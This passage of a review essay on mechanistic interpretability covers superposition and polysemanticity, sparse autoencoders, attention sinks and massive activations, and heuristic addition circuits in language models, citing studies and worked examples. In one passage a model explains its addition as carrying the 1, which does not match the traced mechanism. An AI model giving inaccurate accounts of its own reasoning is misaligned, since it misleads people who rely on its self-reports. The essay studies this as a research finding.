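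h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction that represents one feature, and b is a list of adjustable offsets. The loss is

L = Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

summed over features and inputs, where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i.

Without the ReLU, the network represented only the most important features, one for each dimension. With the ReLU, it did the same when the features were always present. As the features became sparser, it represented more of them, and the less important ones were the first to share dimensions. Sharing adds little error when only one feature is present, because the ReLU sets any negative interference with the others to zero and a negative offset removes small positive interference too. This is why features often settled in pairs that point in opposite directions. Five equally important features in two dimensions, each present 5% of the time, formed a regular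 pentagon.

These shapes match the predicted optimum partly because Elhage and colleagues trained each of these models several times and kept the run with the lowest loss. They explain that they did this because gradient descent had great difficulty with two-dimensional layers. The pentagon therefore shows the best arrangement, but not how reliably training finds it. By Orzack and Sober's standard, the discarded runs also count as evidence.

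The predicted optimum also depends on which options the researchers consider. For two features in one dimension, Elhage and colleagues compared keeping the first, keeping the second, and pointing them in opposite directions. Shi and colleagues report that Tom McGrath then calculated the loss exactly for a version without offsets and found a fourth option. When both features are important and often present, they can point in the same direction, so the network stores roughly their sum.

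### Dividing up the capacity

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, treat the choice of which features share as a budgeting problem. They define the capacity of feature i as

Cᵢ = (Wᵢ · Wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²

where Wᵢ is the feature's direction and the sum runs over all features, including i itself. Capacity is the fraction of a dimension that a feature gets. It is 1 for a feature at right angles to all the others, ½ for each member of an opposite pair of equal length, and 0 for a dropped feature. The capacities can't add up to more than the number of dimensions.

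A feature's marginal gain is how much a little extra capacity for it would lower the loss. If two features share dimensions and one has a higher marginal gain, moving capacity to it from the other would lower the loss. So at the optimum, all features that share dimensions must have the same marginal gain. A feature gets a whole dimension if its marginal gain is above that level even at full capacity, and gets no capacity if its marginal gain is below that level even at zero capacity. The dung fly model balances marginal gains in the same way.

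Scherlis and colleagues solve this exactly for a network that has to compute the sum of vᵢxᵢ², where vᵢ is the importance of feature i, using fewer neurons than features. Each neuron squares a weighted sum of the inputs. The best allocation is

Cᵢ = [(k − 1)vᵢ/λ − 2] / (k − 3)

with results below 0 set to 0 and results above 1 set to 1. Here k is the kurtosis of the features, which is high when a feature is usually zero and occasionally large, and λ takes whatever value makes the capacities add up to the number of neurons. The formula applies when k is above 3.

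For example, take four features and two neurons. Each feature is present a fifth of the time, with values spread evenly around zero, which gives k = 9. The solution has λ = 20:

| Importance | Capacity | Marginal gain from more capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 1,800 |
| 14 | 0.6 | 800 |
| 11 | 0.4 | 800 |
| 4 | 0 | 512 |

The most important feature gets a dimension of its own, the middle two share one, and the network ignores the last. If the features were present more than 60% of the time, k would be below 3 and sharing would never be optimal, so the two most important features would each get a dimension.

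The argument predicts which features share as well as how many. However, it describes only the optimum, and Scherlis and colleagues set aside other causes of polysemanticity. One is rotation. If two features have perpendicular directions that lie at 45° to the neuron axes, both neurons respond to both features, even though the layer has a dimension for each. Superposition is a claim about feature directions, so finding polysemantic neurons isn't enough to establish it.

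### Sharing by accident

In *What Causes Polysemanticity*, Lecomte and colleagues (2024) show that neurons can become polysemantic even when every feature could have its own neuron. They changed the toy model by giving it at least as many neurons as features and adding a penalty on the sum of the absolute activations. Each training input contained a single feature.

In this model, the pressure to represent a feature makes each of the feature's weights grow in proportion to that weight's current size, while the penalty shrinks every weight by the same amount. Large weights grow and small ones vanish until each feature depends on one neuron, usually the one that started with the largest weight. If the same neuron starts with the largest weight for two unrelated features, it can end up representing both. He and colleagues found a similar competition between frequencies in modular addition.

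We can calculate how often this should happen. If each of n features settles at random on one of m neurons, any given pair lands on the same neuron with probability 1/m. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the expected number of shared pairs is

n(n − 1) / 2m

For 64 features and 1,024 neurons, the expected number of feature pairs that share a neuron is 2,016/1,024, or about 2. Even with 16 neurons per feature, the chance that no two features share a neuron is only about 13%. Reducing the expected number of shared pairs to one would take 2,016 neurons.

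About half of these collisions last. If the two features have weights of the same sign on the shared neuron, they interfere, and the larger weight eliminates the smaller one. If the signs are opposite, the ReLU at the output removes the interference, and both features stay on the neuron. The expected number of polysemantic neurons is therefore roughly n²/4m, or about one in this example. The counts in networks trained with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons matched this formula fairly closely.

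In this model, a network with a shared neuron has the same loss as one without, because the two features never occur together in training. The A-reader and the B-reader in the first section's toy case also had equal loss. The shared neuron is optimal, but the starting weights explain why it exists, so it is more like a spandrel than an adaptation.

The model is also simpler than a real network. If two features did sometimes occur together, sharing a neuron would raise the loss, and training might separate them. Training might also get stuck, because the penalty shrinks any small weight that could move a feature to another neuron. The model's neurons can take negative values, which neurons with a ReLU output can't, so sharing by opposite signs doesn't carry over directly to them. Lecomte and colleagues found that noise in the neurons, like the penalty, can cause features to share a neuron.

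Neurons may also come to respond to unrelated features because sharing neurons speeds up learning. In *Make Haste Slowly*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025) trained ReLU networks to list an object's properties, some of which depended on a context given with the object. With three contexts, the networks formed groups of neurons that were each active in two contexts, rather than a separate group for each context. These groups produced some wrong outputs, which other groups cancelled. Jarvis and colleagues show that this arrangement lowers the loss fastest, because neurons active in more contexts receive more of the training signal. The tendency to reuse neurons grew stronger with more contexts and more layers. An argument that considers only which final network is best would miss this cause, because gradient descent favours whatever lowers the loss soonest.

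### Telling the explanations apart

Adding neurons is the most direct way to test why features share them. If features share neurons only because the layer has too few dimensions, sharing should stop once each feature can have its own dimension. If they share by accident, doubling the layer's width should only halve the number of shared neurons. Researchers can run this test on toy models, but nobody knows how many features a language model has, so nobody can say when a layer has enough dimensions for all of them.

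Training with different seeds can't always show whether features share neurons by accident or because capacity is limited. If the sharing is accidental, different features should share in each run. But limited capacity would produce the same result when features are equally important and equally rare, because any pairing is then as good as another. A better test is whether the sharing follows a pattern across seeds. If limited capacity is the cause, features of middling importance should share neurons and the most important ones shouldn't, whereas importance doesn't enter into the count of accidental collisions.

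The strongest evidence for superposition would be recovering more features from a layer than it has dimensions, since neither collisions in a wide layer nor rotation can produce that. The number of features recovered depends on the readout researchers use. In the example with two features in one number, the best linear readout explains only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are, while a readout with a ReLU becomes almost perfect as they get rarer. A failed linear probe therefore doesn't show that a feature is missing. Shi and colleagues found no report of anyone recovering more features than dimensions from a trained network. They add that doing so would still not show which training pressure produced the arrangement.

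Indirect evidence suggests that language models use superposition. Gurnee and colleagues found early neurons that respond to a particular compound word and also to unrelated phrases. The summed activations of three such neurons separated one compound almost perfectly from other combinations of its words, as expected under superposition, but they didn't try to show that features outnumbered neurons. In a toy model with strong superposition, loss falls in proportion to 1/m as the width m grows. Liu and colleagues (2025) fitted an exponent of 0.91 to open language models, close to the toy model's exponent of 1, but they treated every token as a feature and analyzed only the output layer.

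Explanations based on a mechanism's usefulness can easily be wrong. Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU separately to each of 100 features. The network had a lower loss than one that handles 50 features perfectly and ignores the rest, so they concluded that its neurons were sharing the work. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) then showed that the set-up had accidentally mixed the features in the target. When they removed the mixing, the advantage disappeared.

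Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) trained a network on the corrected task with squared error, and it handled half the features and dropped the others. When they used the fourth power of the error instead, which penalizes large errors more heavily, the features shared neurons. Each feature used five to seven neurons, and each neuron served ten to twelve features. Whether sharing was the better solution therefore depended on the form of the loss.

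*What Causes Polysemanticity* presents the accidental explanation as compatible with the capacity explanation. Shi and colleagues conclude that researchers have demonstrated each cause in a separate setting. Nobody has measured how much each contributes to polysemanticity in a trained model.

### Splitting activations into features

Many researchers use sparse autoencoders to find features, mainly because of superposition. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rebuild the first network's activations from a much longer list of numbers, called latents, with only a few active at a time. Researchers hope that each latent will match one feature. If a layer holds more features than dimensions, this requires more latents than dimensions. But if the layer's neurons are polysemantic through accident or rotation, it may hold fewer features than dimensions, and the extra latents would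 then have no real features to match.

An autoencoder can use far more latents than the data has features. Makelov and colleagues (2025) considered data with exactly two underlying features in 100 dimensions. An autoencoder with 1,000 latents scored better on the standard objective than the best one with two, over a wide range of penalties. The researcher chooses the number of latents, so a large number isn't evidence that the data has many features.

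The objective can also distort real features. Suppose one latent represents words that begin with S and another represents the word "short". Both should be active on "short". But if the "short" latent also encodes the initial S, the first latent can stay inactive, and the autoencoder reconstructs the same activations with one active latent instead of two. Chanin and colleagues (2025) found this in the language model Gemma 2, where a latent for words beginning with S failed to respond to "short". Their mathematical version uses two features at right angles, so the distortion doesn't require superposition.

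According to *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026), autoencoders split and merge features because of how often the features occur together. Superposition follows the opposite pattern, since a network gains most when features that rarely occur together share neurons. A latent that mixes two features may therefore reflect the autoencoder's objective, so researchers can't assume that the original network mixes them too. Even assuming superposition, *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) finds that the best autoencoder recovers the true features only when they are extremely sparse.

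Latents can still be useful even if they aren't the network's own features. Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to identify professions from text in which gender predicted the profession perfectly. A person then examined 67 latents that influenced the classifier and disabled the 55 that seemed irrelevant to profession. On balanced data, accuracy for the lowest-scoring group rose from 24% to 76%, while disabling the same number of random latents made no difference.

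Whether polysemanticity can be prevented also depends on its cause. If features share neurons because of unlucky starting weights, a different initialisation or penalty might remove the sharing with little loss of performance, but sharing caused by a shortage of dimensions would return unless the network became wider or represented fewer features. Lecomte and colleagues call for measurements of how much performance a network loses when it shares less, which would show how much of the sharing is avoidable.

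## Attention sinks and extreme activations

Many attention heads in language models put most of their weight on the first token of a text, whatever that token is, and a few activations are hundreds or thousands of times larger than the rest. Both patterns look wasteful. Researchers have explained them as useful, as forced by the architecture, as by-products, or as accidents of training. They have also trained large models without these patterns, a test nobody has yet managed for polysemantic neurons.

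On a typical prompt, Llama 3.1 405B gives almost 80% of its attention to the start token, a marker placed before every text (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, 2025). Researchers call such a token an attention sink. They call extreme values in a network's hidden representation massive activations. According to *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026), a representation typically contains fewer than ten of them. They usually occur at the same tokens as the sinks.

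### A head with nothing to look up

An attention head computes a score s for each token it can see. The softmax function then turns the scores into weights:

aⱼ = e^(sⱼ) / Σₖ e^(sₖ)

The head's output is the sum of the tokens' value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. The weights are positive and add up to 1, so the head can't give every token a weight of zero.

Barbero and colleagues describe a head in the model Gemma 7B that attends to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and to the start token otherwise. Suppose a head of this kind sees the start token and four others:

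| Scores | Weight on start token | Weight on each ordinary token | Weight on apostrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No apostrophe, all scores 0 | 20% | 20% | – |
| No apostrophe, all scores −10 | 20% | 20% | – |
| No apostrophe, start token 6, others 0 | 99.0% | 0.25% | – |
| Apostrophe 12, start token 6, others 0 | 0.25% | 0.0006% | 99.75% |

Lowering all the scores by the same amount doesn't change the attention weights, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. In the first two rows, no token is relevant to the head, but it still adds an average of all five value vectors to the residual stream. In the third row, it adds almost nothing if the start token's value vector is close to zero. In the Gemma head, the start token does have the smallest value vector, and the apostrophe has the largest.

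The start token needs a higher score in longer texts to get the same share of attention. If 1,000 other tokens each had a score of zero, a score of 6 would give the start token only 29% of the weight, and it would need a score of 11.5 to get 99%.

### How extreme activations produce sinks

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how Llama and Qwen models give the first token such high scores. The first token can attend only to itself, so the early attention layers apply the same transformation to it in every text. This moves it towards a direction that an early MLP layer amplifies enormously. In the seven models they tested, at least 98% of the tokens in the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first. Because layers add to the residual stream, the extreme values persist until a late layer cancels them.

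These models also normalise each token's vector before every layer (pre-normalisation), dividing it by its root mean square, which is the square root of the average squared entry. Suppose a vector has 4,096 entries, or channels, and two of them are 1,000 while the rest are about 1. Its root mean square is about 22, so the two large entries become 45 and the others shrink to 0.05. The normalised vector is almost the same whatever the first word was, and heads can learn to give it a high score.

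In fully trained models, sinks often depend on these activations. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test on Llama-3.2-1B that changed one channel of the first token just before the layer that creates the extreme values. The massive activations disappeared, and the first token's share of attention in the next layer fell from 89% to about 46%.

GPT-2 small produces its sink differently. In *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) found that the first MLP layer transforms the signal that marks a token's position, and the sink depends on this transformed signal matching a learned bias in the attention heads. Giving the first token the second token's position signal removed 97% of the sink, while blanking out the first token's content had almost no effect. But other architectures lack one or another of these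 components and still form sinks. Several mechanisms can therefore produce a sink, which suggests a common cause more general than any one circuit.

### Whether sinks prevent over-mixing

Barbero and colleagues argue that because attention sinks are widespread and nobody designed them, "they must provide an important mechanism". Gould and Lewontin objected to exactly this inference from a trait's presence to its usefulness. But Barbero and colleagues also propose a specific function for sinks and test its implications.

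Attention mixes information between tokens, and repeated mixing can make their representations too similar. As a rough illustration, suppose each layer moves every token's vector a fraction m of the way towards the average vector. Each layer then multiplies the differences between tokens by 1 − m. If m is 0.5, less than a billionth of the original difference remains after 32 layers, but if m is 0.05, 19% remains. To keep 19% through the 126 layers of Llama 3.1 405B, m would have to be about 0.013. A head that attends to a sink token with a tiny value vector mixes very little, so sinks could keep m low, and deeper models should need more of them.

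The Llama 3.1 models fit this prediction. In the 8-billion-parameter model, which has 32 layers, 46% of heads give the first token more than 80% of their attention on average. That share rises to 73% in the 70-billion-parameter model, which has 80 layers, and 78% in the largest model. These models also differ in width and number of heads, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of depth.

In another test, Barbero and colleagues changed one word in a prompt to Gemma 7B, for example "greatest" to "best". The change affected the other tokens' representations much more when the prompt had no start token. Li (2026) similarly found in *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* that sink heads in three models damp disturbances more than the same attention weights do when shuffled. But tokens also stay distinct because each layer adds to the residual stream instead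 of replacing it. Li's measure of the token differences left after GPT-2's 12 layers was 0.0005 for attention alone and 0.41 with the residual stream included. Sinks may therefore reduce mixing without being what prevents token representations from collapsing together.

The evidence on text length is mixed. Barbero and colleagues trained models with about 120 million parameters on texts of different lengths. The models trained on 128-token texts had almost no sinks, while those trained on longer texts had many, as the over-mixing account predicts. All the models reached similar losses. The researchers suggest that sinks may therefore be a necessary side effect of handling long texts well, but to show this they would need a model trained on long texts that had no sinks.

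Sun and colleagues obtained a different result with 7-billion-parameter models. Raising the maximum length from 256 to 4,096 tokens increased the share of heads with sinks only from 42% to 46%. The share fell to 13% when they counted the loss only from position 1,024 onwards, where over-mixing should be worst. They conclude that sinks instead let heads ignore distant text when the nearby words are enough for a prediction. The two sets of models differ greatly in size, which might account for part of the disagreement.

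### A task that requires a sink

In *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, Ran-Milo (2026) proves that softmax attention needs a sink to solve one artificial task. Each input has a start token, some ordinary tokens with random content and one trigger. The network must output the average content of the tokens so far, excluding the start token, when it reaches the trigger, and zero at every other position.

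The proof for a single attention layer works by contradiction. Suppose an accurate network puts appreciable weight on ordinary tokens at a position where the output must be zero. Their value vectors must then be close to zero, since considering shorter inputs rules out several large values canceling. But the same value vectors must carry the tokens' content to the output at the trigger. Two inputs that differ only in one such token require different averages, yet the network would give nearly the same output for both. So as the error approaches zero, the weight on the start token must approach 1 at every position except the trigger. For networks with several layers, the theorem guarantees only that a sink appears at some position in at least one layer.

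Ran-Milo also shows that the task doesn't require a sink. If attention uses ReLU instead of softmax, a negative score gives a weight of zero and the weights needn't sum to one, so a head can output zero without attending to any token. Trained networks behaved as predicted, with strong sinks under softmax and none under ReLU.

Someone who assumed optimality would correctly predict the sink in this task, but the sink is there mostly because of the architecture. But the theorem is about error on the worst possible input, and a language model can tolerate small errors on rare inputs. The theorem also can't explain why as many as 78% of heads have sinks. In one accurate four-layer network that Ran-Milo trained, at least one head had no sink.

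### Giving heads another way to switch off

If sinks exist because softmax gives heads no other way to do nothing, adding another way should make the sinks disappear. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) multiplied each head's output by a gate, a learned value between 0 and 1 that depends on the current token. In models trained from scratch, the first token's average share of attention fell from 46.7% to 4.8%.

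Gates also improved performance. In a model with 15 billion parameters, they lowered perplexity from 6.03 to 5.76. (Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better.) Using the same number of extra parameters for more heads lowered it only to 5.95. But a gate also adds a non-linear step that makes each head more flexible, so the improvement doesn't show that sinks were harmful.

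Sun and colleagues tested which property of the gate reduces sinks. The share of heads with sinks fell from 46% to about 5% when the gate's value depended on the token's current representation, but stayed above 40% when each gate had a fixed learned value. The softmax explanation predicts this difference, since a head that is useful only sometimes has to switch off in response to the input.

Models in general use show the same pattern. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that activations in two channels of the first token exceed 1,000 in Qwen3-235B, while the largest activation in Qwen3-Next, which has gates, is 38.5. OpenAI's GPT-OSS has no gates, but its softmax includes an extra learned score that belongs to no token and can absorb unwanted weight. Its real tokens have neither sinks nor massive activations.

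Sinks may have uses other than letting a head do nothing. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) reports two kinds of sink in networks that process images. Some sink tokens have tiny value vectors, as in the apostrophe head. Others have value vectors of ordinary size, so the head adds the same information to every position. Gates eliminated the first kind but increased the second. Researchers who look only at attention weights would confuse the two and might look for one purpose behind both.

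### Whether extreme activations are a by-product

Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch, changing one part of the recipe at a time:

| Change to the standard model | Perplexity | Heads with sinks | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Also normalise each layer's output | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Squash each channel separately instead of normalising | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
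| Add a gate to each channel of each head | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Count the loss only from position 1,024 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

The second and third rows show that sinks can form without massive activations. In the last row, sinks became rarer while the largest activation grew tenfold. Sun and colleagues conclude that the two usually occur together only because pre-normalisation lets extreme values build up in the residual stream and turns them into a nearly constant vector that heads can use as a sink. On this view, their co-occurrence is a by-product, although sinks still do something useful.

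Qiu and colleagues (2026) propose that the extreme values have a function of their own. When one channel is very large, normalisation shrinks all the others, as it shrank the ordinary entries from 1 to 0.05 in the example above. A network can therefore use the large channel to control the scale of the rest. When the researchers capped activations at 100 while training a 2-billion-parameter model, training broke down. A cap of 1,000 raised the final loss from 1.964 to 1.970. In a model with gates, even a cap of 10 raised the final loss by only 0.003.

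These findings conflict less than they seem to. Sun and colleagues give perplexity to one decimal place, and two models whose perplexities both round to 10.1 can differ in loss by almost 0.01. Their experiments could therefore have missed increases in loss as small as those the caps caused.

Sun and colleagues found that squashing each channel separately did no harm, but Qiu and colleagues found that it raised the loss by 0.259, a large increase. The difference may be due to the learning rate (the size of each training step). Sun and colleagues used 0.0003. Qiu and colleagues trained their standard model at 0.0043, but the squashed version was stable only at 0.0005, the lowest rate they tried. Extreme activations might therefore help a network train quickly, even if the best finished network would not have them.

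### What chance and the optimiser decide

Even if a network benefits from a few extreme channels, the training objective doesn't determine which ones. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, compared three versions of Pythia-410m that differ only in their seed. The three largest channels at the sink token were 357, 130 and 966 in the first version, 110, 345 and 27 in the second, and 424, 584 and 216 in the third. No channel appears twice, which would happen about 97% of the time if each run picked three of the model's 1,024 channels at random. In the one run they followed closely, the three channels that ended up largest were already the top three by about step 4,000 of 143,000 and stayed there. The starting weights also determined which frequency each neuron used in modular addition.

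The size of the activations depends on how the network is trained. Normalisation makes a token's overall scale almost irrelevant to the network's output, but the gradient that reaches the token is inversely proportional to the token's root mean square. A sink token receives gradients from all the later tokens that attend to it, and its large size reduces them. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* similarly proposes that gates suppress massive activations because they reduce the gradient reaching the sink token.

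Weight decay limits this growth. McClendon and colleagues continued training a small model, with and without weight decay, from a point where its massive activations were near their peak. The typical size of its activations kept rising without decay and fell with it. The peak size of the massive activation was roughly proportional to one over the square root of the decay strength, so quadrupling the decay strength would roughly halve it. Sun and colleagues found that turning off weight decay raised the largest activation from 3,818 to 12,275 and made perplexity slightly worse.

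Extreme activations also depend on the optimiser, or learning rule. McClendon and colleagues cite work by Park and colleagues, who replaced the standard optimiser, Adam, and trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens without the usual extreme activations. The training objective alone therefore can't explain them.

### Removing a part and training without it

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, seem to contradict the evidence from gates. They weakened the sink in Qwen3-4B by setting some of the first token's channels to zero before each attention layer. Zeroing a tenth of the channels improved the model's average score on five benchmarks from 64.4 to 64.9, but zeroing all of them reduced it to 37.9. They conclude that eliminating sinks completely is harmful.

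However, the model had learned to rely on its sinks, and its other weights had not been adjusted for their removal. When Shi and colleagues fine-tuned the model with all those channels removed, the average was 62.2, which recovers about 92% of the drop. The score on one set of mathematics problems fell from 20.3 to 14.6 after the same fine-tuning, but that comparison is less clear because they removed the channels in many layers during fine-tuning and in only one during the mathematics test. They did not train a model from scratch without the channels.

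They added gates to the finished model and fine-tuned it. It scored 49.5 on a test of general knowledge, compared with 53.6 after ordinary fine-tuning. Gates improved performance when Qiu and colleagues included them from the start of training. Whether gates help or harm a network can therefore depend on whether it has already learned to work without them.

Ablation and retraining measure different things:

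cost of ablation = loss of the trained network with the part removed − loss of the trained network

need for the part = loss of the best network without the part − loss of the trained network

The ablated network is one of the possible networks without the part, so the best of those must do at least as well. The increase in loss from ablation is therefore only an upper limit on the need for the part. If the increase is close to zero, the network can do about as well without the part. If it is large, the need could still be zero, or even negative if some network without the part would do better than the current one. A large increase shows that this network depends on the part, but showing that it is optimal would require comparing it with other networks.

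Barbero and colleagues' experiments show that a model can depend heavily on a start token it could have learned to do without. Removing the token from a model that had always seen it in first place raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56, which is like lowering the probability given to the right token from 6.8% to 0.05%. A model trained without a fixed start token had a loss of 2.70 on text alone. That model still formed a sink on whichever token came first, so the experiment doesn't show that sinks are unnecessary.

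Training a network without a part can also mislead, because gradient descent may not find the best network that lacks the part. For example, training broke down under a cap of 100, but it might have worked with a different learning rate. Success is more informative than failure, because one good network without the part shows that the task doesn't require it.

The gated models are successes of this kind, and they show that predicting text well doesn't require sinks. But their architecture is different, so they don't show whether an ordinary softmax model could do equally well without sinks. Researchers could test this by penalising attention to the first token from the start of training. Ran-Milo expects such a model to either lose some of its ability to do nothing or form a sink elsewhere.

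### Which explanations compete

Several of these explanations are compatible because they answer different questions. Softmax explains why an idle head must still put its attention weight somewhere, and over-mixing is a proposed reason why so many heads are idle. Pre-normalisation explains why sinks and massive activations usually occur together. Weight decay and the optimiser help explain how large the activations become, and chance explains which channels carry them.

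Shi and colleagues attribute attention sinks to massive activations rather than to softmax. Sun and colleagues found that some models formed sinks with only small activations, which is strong evidence against this as a general explanation. However, massive activations do sustain the sinks in many fully trained models.

Sun and colleagues also disagree with the 2026 study by Qiu and colleagues about whether extreme activations are useful in an ordinary pre-normalised model. Capping them does damage, which suggests that they are useful, at least during training. But other designs match or beat the standard model without them, so their usefulness depends on the architecture.

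The third dispute, over why heads are idle so often, remains open. Gated models could help settle it, because a gate's value shows directly how far a head is switched off. If idleness prevents over-mixing, heads should be idle more often in deeper networks of the same width. If idleness lets heads ignore distant text, they should be idle mainly where the nearby words are enough to predict the next one.

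## Heuristics in place of general algorithms

Attention sinks look wasteful, but heads with nothing to look up can use them. Other mechanisms look crude because people know an exact method for the same task, such as the addition procedure taught in school, Newton's laws for planetary orbits, or looking up one fact and then the other to answer a two-step question. Researchers who examined how networks handle these tasks often found heuristics instead, rules that work in many but not all cases. Training may have stopped short of the best mechanism, or it may have rewarded something other than the task the researchers had in mind.

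### Three accounts of one sum

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four language models as they completed prompts such as "226 − 68 =". In Llama 3 8B, the model they examined most closely, every whole number below 1,000 is a single token, so the model receives no separate digits and has to produce the whole answer in one step.

About 200 neurons in each of the later layers were enough to produce correct answers, and 91% of these neurons matched a simple rule. One neuron responds to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond when, for example, the first number is even. Each rule adds a little to the scores of many numbers, and the right answer usually ends up with the highest score. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". When they disabled all the neurons for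 one rule, accuracy on the problems it covers fell by 29 points on average, from about 95%.

For example, four such rules could together solve 36 + 59: the result is between 80 and 100, between 90 and 110, odd, and a multiple of 5. Only 95 fits all four.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe addition geometrically. They tested three models on every sum of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%. Each model represented a number by its position along a line and on four circles, where positions repeat every 2, 5, 10 or 100 numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add angles, as in the Clock algorithm for modular addition:

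| Circle repeats every | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Sum of angles | Meaning for the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | Odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | Multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | Ends in 5 |
| 100 | 130° | 212° | 342° | 95, give or take whole hundreds |

To check that GPT-J uses the line and circles, they ran it on a sum with the wrong first number and then inserted activations for the right one. At the best layer, activations rebuilt from only the line and circles raised the score of the right answer 86% as much as the real ones did. They couldn't isolate the step that combines the two numbers, and they acknowledge that the Clock may be one of several methods.

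Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path estimated the sum as near 92. Another looked up that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together these give 95. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so the estimate only has to be within five of the right answer. When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it described adding the ones and carrying the 1, which didn't match the mechanism they had found. Their tracing method studies a simplified copy of the network, and it gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

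### How far the accounts conflict

The three accounts largely describe the same kind of computation at different scales. The circle of 100 gives the rough size of the answer and the circle of 10 gives its last digit, matching the two paths in Claude. A neuron that responds to a range of results covers an arc of the largest circle or a stretch of the line. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence of this link in Llama 3.1 8B, where it identifies 28 neurons in one layer that add numbers. These neurons form clusters, each of which computes the sum on a circle of a single size.

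The circles and the two paths also predict the same mistake, an answer that is ten too low. Suppose each circle scores a candidate answer by the cosine of its angle from the right one, and the four scores are added with equal weight. Then 95 scores 4.00 and 94 scores only 1.12, but 85 scores 3.81, because only the largest circle separates numbers that are ten apart. A rough estimate that is too low by more than five would also lead to 85, as would forgetting to carry the 1 in the school method. Wrong answers alone may therefore not show which method a model uses.

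Researchers still disagree about whether the mechanism counts as a general algorithm. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) calls Llama's addition circuit general and reliable, even though it consists of parallel parts that are each ambiguous on their own. Nikankin and colleagues deny that the models they studied use a robust algorithm. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) reports that a small Llama model's accuracy collapsed on longer numbers even after its internal representation of sums had improved. These views are compatible if the mechanism handles nearly all short numbers but has no procedure for adding longer ones.

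### Why a patchwork might be nearly optimal

Transformers can learn an exact method for addition. In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained a transformer only on addition, and it learned to add six-digit numbers accurately. But a language model is trained to predict text of every kind, and sums are a tiny part of that text.

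Learning to add perfectly might barely lower a network's average loss. Suppose that one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum, and that the network gives the right answer a probability of 0.8. Perfect addition would lower the loss on those tokens by 0.22, but the average loss by only about 0.00002. If the neurons needed for perfect addition could instead lower the loss by 0.01 on 1% of all tokens, the average would fall by 0.0001, more than four times as much. The network would then add imperfectly at the architecture optimum.

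The patchwork may also suit the forms in which addition occurs in text. Lindsey and colleagues found that the feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" was active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The model had to predict the year of publication, which is 1959 plus the volume number, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the prediction changed to 1998. The model had to recall the journal's starting date, and separate features for its approximate value and its last digit contributed to the answer. Similarly, *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) found that the rules individual neurons follow largely stay the same whether a problem appears in symbols, words or code.

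Feucht and colleagues found the same reuse in questions about the calendar. Asked for the month six months after August, Llama 3.1 8B first adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. When they copied the intermediate result into an ordinary addition prompt, the model tended to answer 14. A network trained only on months could work directly on a circle of 12, like the networks trained on modular addition. Llama's extra step causes errors. When the model answered months questions wrongly, such as twenty months after October, the intermediate sum was still correct in 63% of the tests. The extra step is a poor design for months, but using one adder for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums may be a good use of limited neurons.

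Depth is another limit. In the school method of addition, each carry depends on the columns to its right, but a language model writes the leftmost digits first and has a fixed number of layers for each token. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) found in *The Lookahead Limitation* that models look only one column ahead to decide whether to carry. For two numbers with random digits, that column leaves the carry undecided only when its digits add up to 9, which happens 10% of the time. For four numbers, the incoming carry can be as large as 3, so the carry is undecided whenever the column's sum ends in 7, 8 or 9, which happens 30% of the time. The heuristic therefore works fairly well for two numbers but badly for several.

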